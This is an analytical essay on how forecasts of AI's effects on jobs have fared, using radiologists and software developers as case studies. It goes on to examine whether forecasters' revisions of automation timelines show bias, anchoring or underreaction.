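At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, said that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that within five years deep learning, which is AI built from large neural networks, would do better than radiologists, who interpret X-rays and other medical scans. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, he added that it might take ten years. People who quote him often leave that out, but it hardly makes the forecast more accurate, since the ten years have now passed.

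Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted what software would be able to do, but his advice also depended on hospitals then needing far fewer radiologists. US radiologists typically spend five or six years in residency, the training that follows medical school, so a doctor who began in 2016 would have finished in 2021 or 2022. If hospitals had followed the advice, almost no new radiologists would have finished training since then.

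The number of active US radiologists grew by about 10 percent in ten years, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. In May 2026, 7,469 positions were open, about a fifth of them for more than 60 days. Some hospitals' radiology staffs grew much faster. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists in 2025, 55 percent more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

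### What the software can do

Chicago Booth Review argues that Hinton was not wrong about the technology, noting that the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These products spot possible tumors, flag urgent scans, measure organs, sharpen images and help draft reports. The list is good evidence that AI is useful in radiology, but not that it does better than radiologists. The FDA clears most of them because they are about as safe and effective as a product already on the market, and each usually handles a narrow task. The count also doesn't show how many hospitals use them.

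Clinical trials are better evidence. In 2023 Kristina Lång and colleagues reported early results from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 80,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, one radiologist still read every scan, but a second read only those that software rated as highest risk. This group had 44 percent fewer readings, and the radiologists found 244 cancers, compared with 203 in the group without AI. The saving would be smaller in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

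In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects radiologists and AI to interpret most images together, with AI making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient", as quoted in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. His original sentence about deep learning can be read as referring only to image analysis, but his advice to stop training radiologists does not fit that reading, because more efficient radiologists still have to be trained.

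### Why hospitals still hire them

Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, emphasizes that radiologists also consult with other doctors and monitor patients, and that some perform procedures. If software reads the scans, he argues, they spend more time on this other work. This explains why the occupation would survive, but not why it would grow. If reading scans took half as long and the other work stayed the same, hospitals could manage with fewer radiologists.

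Law and insurance also keep a person involved. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, and it is unclear who would be responsible if software missed a tumor. These rules would apply even to software better than any radiologist. But they don't prevent a radiologist from working faster, so they can't fully explain the shortage either.

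Rising demand can. The population is aging, more people have health insurance, and AI tools have themselves made scans faster and cheaper to produce. Radiology caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. If the number of radiologists grew by about 7 percent in the same period, in line with the ten-year figure, the cases per radiologist rose to

1.25 / 1.07 = 1.17 times their earlier level

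This would mean about 14 percent less time per case if radiologists worked the same hours and the cases were no harder. Software may not account for all of that reduction. Jeff Chang, a doctor who co-founded a company that sells AI for radiology reports, says that radiologists are burning out as their caseloads grow, and that the company's product saves close to an hour per shift. AI has so far saved only a modest amount of labor for growing demand to offset. The employment forecast failed partly because demand grew and partly because the software took over much less of the work than Hinton expected.

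### Programmers and software developers

US statistics divide people who make software into two main occupations. Computer programmers write, modify and test code, while software developers also design the software and work out what its users need. Frey and Osborne's classifier scored programmers at 0.48 in 2013. Applications developers scored 0.042 and systems software developers 0.13, so both counted as low risk. The study treated design as creative work.

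Writing code is now one of the things AI does best. In October 2023, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues published SWE-bench, a test made up of 2,294 real problems from open-source projects. To solve a problem, a model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. The best model at the time solved about 2 percent. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 81 percent of a subset of 500 problems that people had checked for fairness.

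Developers now give such work to agents, programs that search through a project, edit its files, run the tests and try again if any fail. The developer describes the task and reviews the result. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at about 75 percent, according to Outlook Business' *What Jobs Will AI Replace?* (2026), which summarizes Anthropic's study. They rank so high partly because of who uses Claude, but computing was also near the top in the 2023 ratings.

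AI spread faster in programming than in trucking or radiology, probably because it faced fewer obstacles. An agent needs no new vehicle or physician's signature, and a developer can often check its work by running a test. A low score in 2013 underestimated what machines would be able to do. It was still partly right, because the Oxford group's standard was whether machines could do every task, and a person still has to decide what to build and take responsibility when it fails.

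### Different titles, different histories

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 343,700 computer programmers in 2012 and 121,200 in 2024.

| Occupation | Score in 2013 | Jobs in 2012 | Jobs in 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | 343,700 | 121,200 | −65 percent |
| Software developers | 0.042 and 0.13 | 1,018,000 | About 1,690,000 | +66 percent |

Programmers had a higher score in 2013 than developers, and their number has since fallen while the number of developers has grown. This supports the scores less than it first appears to. Language models cannot have caused most of the decline, since the number of programmers had already fallen to about 147,000 by 2022. It fell by about 8 percent a year in the decade before ChatGPT and about 9 percent a year in the two years after. Some of the change is also just relabelling, because employers increasingly call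 people who write code developers, and the Bureau revised its job categories during this period. Counting the two occupations together largely avoids this problem, and their combined number grew by about 33 percent.

The Bureau expects the number of programmers to fall another 6 percent between 2024 and 2034, according to its *Computer Programmers* profile. That would be a much slower decline than in the previous two years, when the number fell 18 percent.

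The Bureau of Labor Statistics has become less optimistic about software developers. ACTE's *BLS Releases 2024-34 Employment Projections* lists 287,900 new jobs for developers over that decade, a figure that must include software testers, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) gives 267,700 for developers alone. The Bureau's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* projects 185,400 new jobs for developers and testers together from 2025 to 2035, on top of 1.9 million in 2025. That gain is 36 percent smaller than the one projected a year earlier, but the projected growth of 10 percent is still almost three times the average for all occupations.

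Age matters more than these totals show. In the first version of the ADP payroll study, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20 percent below its late-2022 peak in July 2025, while employment of older developers had continued to grow. The end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of this, but a slump in the technology industry cannot explain the wider pattern across jobs exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, excluded technology firms and computer occupations and still found that young people in exposed jobs fell behind.

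### Where each forecast went wrong

| Forecast | Capability | Adoption | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers, 2004: software can't handle traffic | Underestimated | Not forecast | Not forecast |
| Truck drivers, about 2016: automation is close | Expected too early | Expected too early | Not yet tested |
| Radiologists, 2016: stop training them | Expected too early | Limited by payment rules and liability | Grew instead of shrinking |
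| Software developers, 2013: low risk | Underestimated | Not forecast | Grew overall, fell among the young |

These cases show how a forecast can fail, but not how common each kind of failure is. Writers often cite radiologists because Hinton's forecast was so confident and failed so visibly. Someone who chose telemarketers, typists and photo processors instead would find that all three occupations shrank by half or more, and might conclude that warnings about automation usually come true.

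Even three occupations drawn at random would show little about the rest. If 37 percent of all such forecasts were wrong, three chosen at random would all be wrong about one time in twenty (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). So if all three forecasts turned out to be wrong, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 37 to 100 percent.

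## Whether the revisions show bias or anchoring

Most forecasters who revised an estimate because machines had improved moved it toward more automation or an earlier date. They may have been too cautious and kept correcting the same mistake, or machines may have improved faster than anyone could reasonably have expected, surprising every forecaster at once. Economists have tests that can distinguish between these explanations, but the tests need more data than automation forecasters have published. Some biases are clear without those tests, the evidence only suggests others, and several claims can't be tested yet.

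### Forecast efficiency

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available at the time. Suppose an economist predicts December's unemployment rate in January, again in April and again in July. If the economist can tell in April that the July forecast will probably be higher, the April forecast should already be higher. The next revision should therefore be zero on average, whatever the earlier revisions were:

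E[*r*ₜ₊₁ | *r*ₜ, *r*ₜ₋₁, …] = 0

Here *r*ₜ is the revision at time *t*, the new forecast minus the previous one. E is the expected value, given everything to the right of the bar.

Large revisions do not break this rule. Mankiw and Shapiro's *News or Noise* studied the first official estimates of US output. When an estimate showed no growth in a quarter, one could be only 80 percent confident that the final annual rate would fall between −2.8 and +2.8 percent. But nobody could have forecast the revisions, so the statisticians had used their information well.

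A run of revisions in one direction is more suspicious. Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and in 50 of 51 tests, each revision tended to go in the same direction as the last. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) had earlier examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982 and found that major forecasters absorbed news slowly, as if they disliked large, sudden changes that would make them look inconsistent. Automation forecasters may well do the same.

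Showing it is much harder, because there are so few revisions. If each revision is equally likely to go up or down, the chance that *n* of them all go the same way is

2 × (1/2)ⁿ

If each revision were equally likely to move a forecast earlier or later, the chance of all of them going the same way would be 25 percent for three revisions and 3 percent for six. Researchers usually want a figure below 5 percent, so a single series needs at least six revisions before a run in one direction is evidence of bias. McKinsey has revised its main adoption date once. The conference surveys of AI researchers have produced three revisions, each from a new sample of people, and these went in different directions. The date for automating all occupations moved 26 years later in 2022 and then 48 years earlier in 2023.

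Adding different forecasters together does not solve the problem, because ChatGPT prompted many of their revisions at once.

### McKinsey's midpoint

McKinsey's date for automating half of working time comes closest to a forecast that this test could use. The midpoint was about 2053 for the work people did in 2016 and 2045 for the work of 2023, so the expected wait shrank by 15 years:

2053 − 2016 = 37 years

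2045 − 2023 = 22 years

37 − 22 = 15 years

McKinsey's forecast went from 37 years away to 22, but seven of those 15 years had passed between the two estimates, so McKinsey moved the date by only eight years. Counting from the first forecast's publication in 2017 also gives eight.

Even the eight-year figure is uncertain, because the McKinsey Global Institute, the firm's research arm, originally gave the date as 2055, and the 2023 report restated it as about 2053. Measured from 2055, the revision is ten years, which may be why McKinsey called it "roughly a decade". Both figures are small compared with the original margin of error, as the institute had said the halfway point could come up to 20 years earlier or later.

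The claim that McKinsey's adoption dates are inefficient can't be tested yet, because a single revision can't establish a pattern. An efficient forecaster would also have moved the date earlier about half the time, and the two versions do not describe exactly the same event.

There is also a technical problem with applying the rule to dates. It holds for averages and for probabilities, but not for medians or midpoints. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that machines will reach some milestone in 2030 and a 40 percent chance that they will reach it in 2050. The median date is 2030. Once the truth is known, the median either stays where it is or jumps 20 years, so its expected revision is 0.4 × 20 = 8 years later, although the forecaster has made no mistake. The average date, 2038, does not drift in this way:

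0.6 × (−8) + 0.4 × 12 = 0

Most published AI forecasts give a median or a midpoint. Bias would be easier to check if forecasters instead published the probability of an event by a fixed year and updated it regularly.

### Why the German series does not qualify

The longest run of revisions in one direction comes from Germany, where the IAB's estimate of the share of employees in highly automatable occupations rose from 15 percent in 2013 to 34 percent in 2019, and rose again in 2022. Each estimate describes what machines could do that year, not what they would do later, so the increases don't correct earlier errors or show that the IAB kept underestimating machines.

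The series would be testable only if the IAB had predicted in 2013 what share it would find in 2016. McKinsey's estimates of technical potential and the exposure scores have the same limitation. They can show that researchers credited machines with more ability over time, but not whether the researchers should have foreseen this change.

### Errors after a revision

Another test compares revisions with what eventually happened. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, related forecast errors to forecast revisions with an equation of this form:

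*e* = *a* + *b* × *r* + *u*

The error, *e*, is the outcome minus the latest forecast, and *r* is the latest revision. The constant *a* measures any steady tendency for forecasts to be too low or too high, and *u* is chance. If *b* is positive, forecasters who raise a forecast tend to raise it too little (underreaction), and if *b* is negative, they tend to raise it too much.

Suppose a forecaster expects 20 percent of firms to use AI next year, raises this to 24 percent after new data, and the outcome is 26 percent. The revision was 4 points and the remaining error is 2 points. If that ratio held over many forecasts, *b* would be 0.5, and the forecaster would be using

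1 / (1 + 0.5) = 2/3

of what the news implied.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko found widespread underreaction in US and international forecasts. This need not mean that individuals are biased, because averaging forecasts, as most surveys of AI experts do, can itself produce underreaction. If a hundred experts each learn something different and unreliable about AI, each sensibly gives the new information only partial weight. Averaging their forecasts largely cancels the random errors in that information but keeps the experts' caution, so the average moves too little.

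The equation also assumes that people keep forecasting in the same way. Frydman, in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable*, identifies this assumption as essential to the test. It would be a poor assumption here. Goldman Sachs, for instance, raised its displacement estimate in 2026 because it changed its method.

The bigger obstacle is the lack of outcomes to compare the forecasts with. McKinsey's range of dates for its halfway point starts in 2030, and Goldman's displacement forecast covers ten years that have not yet passed. Employers' forecasts for the World Economic Forum have come due, but each edition named a new target year, so employers never revised their forecast for a given year.

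The yearly pace those employers expected is a rough substitute. In 2018 they expected machines' share of work to rise by about 3.3 percentage points a year, in 2020 by 2.8 and in 2023 by 2. Between 2018 and 2023 the share actually rose by about 1 point a year. They lowered their expectations each time, but by less than their own experience would have justified. That suggests underreaction, which in this case kept forecasts of automation too high. The evidence is weak because each edition surveyed different companies and the 2023 question was confusing.

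### What would count as anchoring

In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring, the tendency to estimate an unknown quantity by starting from some number and adjusting it too little. In one experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who had seen 10 and 45 percent among those who had seen 65.

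The experiment is convincing because the wheel had nothing to do with Africa, so any influence it had was a mistake. A forecaster's previous estimate does contain information, so staying close to it may be sensible. Suppose an old estimate puts a milestone 40 years away and new evidence points to 20. If both are equally reliable, the right answer is 30. A forecaster who moves only to 37 is anchored, and will probably have to revise downward again. But an outsider who sees the move from 40 to 37 can't tell whether it shows anchoring or caution, because they don't know how reliable the forecaster thought the new evidence was.

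Estimates can also stay the same for reasons unrelated to judgment. McKinsey published its two sets of adoption dates six years apart, and its experts may have changed their minds long before the second report. Researchers also reuse old ratings. Mouchel and colleagues found that employment research from 2026 still used exposure labels from 2023. The economists had kept those labels because they hadn't rated the tasks again, rather than because they resisted new evidence.

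Shared data can make forecasters look anchored to one another. If they all extend the same trend line, they will make the same errors and correct them at the same time. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found that the record of AI progress relies heavily on a few sources, and that benchmarks sometimes changed their scale or testing procedure between versions.

### Evidence of anchoring in AI forecasts

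The clearest candidate for anchoring is a forecast of AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey that asked 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, to make predictions for the end of 2025. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting value of $4.7 billion, which partly dated from August 2024. By the end of that year, revenue was already about $6.4 billion.

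The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold. The same growth from the correct starting value would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated number can account for roughly 40 percent of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth. It is also unclear whether this was anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's sense, because respondents had good reason to trust a figure printed in the survey.

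Other answers in the same survey suggest that respondents were not strongly anchored to old scores. Some started from an outdated score of 55 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 programming problems, when a newer model had already reached 72 percent. The median forecast was still too high, at 88 percent against an outcome of 81 percent. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score jumped from 2 to about 24 percent while the survey was still open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that forecasts made after the jump were much higher than those made before it, and the final median of 40 percent was almost exactly right.

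Following the same people over time is a better way to look for anchoring. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey of 49 people who had also answered the 2016 survey. Their dates for human-level AI had not changed significantly, although their dates for nearer milestones had moved earlier. They may have been anchored to their earlier dates for human-level AI, or they may have seen no reason to change them. With only 49 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate shift.

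The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a larger group of experts and superforecasters. In spring 2026, 264 of them rated AI's likely impact by 2040 for the second time in nine months, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8. On average, the experts raised their ratings by 0.2 levels and the superforecasters by 0.4. Overall, 74 percent stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15 percent moved up and 11 percent moved down by more than that. Anchored people would make small changes like these, but so would reasonable people after nine months of fairly ordinary news. A third round would help, because the institute could then check whether people who raised their ratings in the second round tended to raise them again.

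The panel also forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. At the time, AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80 percent success, and the median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours. A new model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, so the forecast looks low in hindsight. The experts still seem to have extended the long-run trend rather than anchored on the current value, because their forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, close to the trend up to early 2025.

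In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) gives a similar explanation for why some of his own forecasts were too low. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose numbers halfway between the slower and faster trends. This is a sensible hedge if both trends are equally likely. Todd also admits to a real mistake. He treated a rise from 10 to 20 percent on a benchmark as much bigger than a rise from 2 to 4 percent, even though both are a doubling.

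Only one part of this record has the random assignment that made the wheel experiment convincing. In the surveys, AI researchers randomly assigned to estimate a probability gave much later dates than those asked for a year, which shows that wording moves these forecasts by many years. The fixed periods printed in the probability question may have acted as anchors, but *Forecasting AI Progress* does not settle the cause. Testing whether forecasters anchor on their own earlier estimates would require an experiment, such as showing a random half of a panel their previous answers.

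### Capability, adoption and jobs

A common view is that forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how quickly it will change work. The first claim has good support for language models up to 2023, enough to fairly call the error a bias for that technology and period. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest whose forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7 percent on the MATH benchmark by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20 percent extremely unlikely. The best model scored about 50 percent. In a follow-up contest for 2023, forecasts were again too low, and those of AI experts were even lower. The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament also guessed too low.

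After that, the errors depended more on who made the forecast. The table gives results from the survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 40 percent | 40.7 percent | About right |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
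| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 88 percent | 80.9 percent | Too high |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60 percent | 72.6 percent | Too low |
| Cybench, computer security | 62 percent | 82 percent | Too low |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans calling technology the country's top problem | 2 percent | 0.6 percent | Too high |

These people expected fast progress and were roughly right about the benchmarks, but a broader group was not. In August 2025, Todd forecast for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel that FrontierMath scores would reach 32 percent by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score was 94 percent by September. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but by Todd's account it seems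 to have solved one in September 2026.

Other forecasts overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of extremely fast progress, *AI 2027*, and found that the quantities they had predicted were changing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. The best-known example from before language models is driverless trucks, which many people in 2016 expected years too early. Laundry-folding robots were also not ready by the predicted date. AI forecasters have therefore underestimated capability mainly in software that works with text, code and mathematics.

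Forecasters don't underestimate progress in every technology. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the people who underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament overestimated climate technology. Climate experts expected machines to remove 0.6 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, sixty times the actual amount. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable energy to cost $3.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. On the 38 tournament questions whose outcomes are known, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. That rule misses sudden accelerations, but it doesn't overestimate a technology because its prototypes look promising.

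The evidence that people generally overestimate adoption is weaker than the popular summary implies. It at most suggests such a bias for the years before 2024, and later evidence contradicts it. Employers expected machines to take over work faster than they have, and US businesses in 2023 were too optimistic about their own use of AI. Since 2025, however, the errors have mostly been underestimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work in 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7 percent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but they had passed $100 billion by July. Revenue is an imperfect measure of adoption, because a few heavy users can account for much of it.

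Whether job forecasts look biased depends on which forecasts are counted. Famous warnings, such as Kai-Fu Lee's that AI would replace half of all jobs within ten years, look far too high if they referred to actual job losses. Todd notes, however, that most forecasters expected no large effect on employment by now, and they were right. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has even underestimated job losses, as when it predicted only about a third of the eventual decline in photo processing jobs.

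Businesses still expect bigger effects than they have seen. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than 80 percent of firms reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity over the past three years, although executives forecast a cut in jobs over the next three. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that expected job reductions exceed observed ones in nearly every business function. This gap would suggest bias if firms had been making the same forecast for years without result, but AI is still spreading, so the forecasts may be correct. The evidence therefore suggests that the best-known warnings overpredicted job losses, but most current forecasts cannot yet be tested.

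### What publishers stand to gain

McKinsey and Cognizant gain from high estimates because they sell services that help companies use AI. Investors in companies that build AI like to hear that models will soon do most work, but voters and regulators may not, so these companies have a reason to make bold claims about what AI can do while reassuring people about jobs. A statistical agency has nothing to sell, but it would be embarrassed if it told students to avoid an occupation that then grew, so it has a reason to keep its revisions small.

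An unusual forecast attracts attention to the forecaster, while one close to the consensus is safer for the forecaster's reputation if it turns out wrong. Nordhaus and Durlauf saw possible signs that forecasters moved toward the consensus. But because forecasters have reasons to move either toward the consensus or away from it, these motives can explain almost any forecast after the fact.

Commercial interest can't be the whole reason that estimates rose, because the publicly funded IAB raised its figures too. Todd's comparison also suggests that forecasts from interested parties can be worth considering. AI company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, as their interests would suggest, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18. But superforecasters, who had nothing to sell, were further from the truth. This comparison is one writer's scoring of a selection of forecasts.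 To measure the effect of interests properly, researchers would need many people with different interests to answer the same question on the same day. Without that, there is little evidence beyond sponsors' motives that they influenced job forecasts.

### Forecasts that cannot yet be too early

The forecasts that people have checked are not a representative sample. Reviewers are more likely to look up an old prediction after a surprise, and a consultancy does not have to disclose that it has dropped a model.

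A less obvious distortion comes from forecasts whose dates haven't arrived. A forecast that machines will do something by 2050 can already have proved too late, if machines can do it now, but it can't yet have proved too early. Suppose researchers in 2016 gave each of ten tasks a 50 percent chance of automation by 2050 and a 20 percent chance by 2026, and machines can now do two of them. Anyone who looks only at those two will conclude that the researchers were 24 years too slow, even though a 20 percent chance implies about two tasks in ten.

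This weakens the evidence from the largest misses, including the Putnam contest, which AI mastered 25 years ahead of its median date. A fair test compares the number of tasks machines can do today with the number forecasters expected by now, across all the tasks in the forecasts, including those still unfinished. The conference surveys collected enough points on each person's curve for this comparison, but the commonly quoted median dates are not enough.
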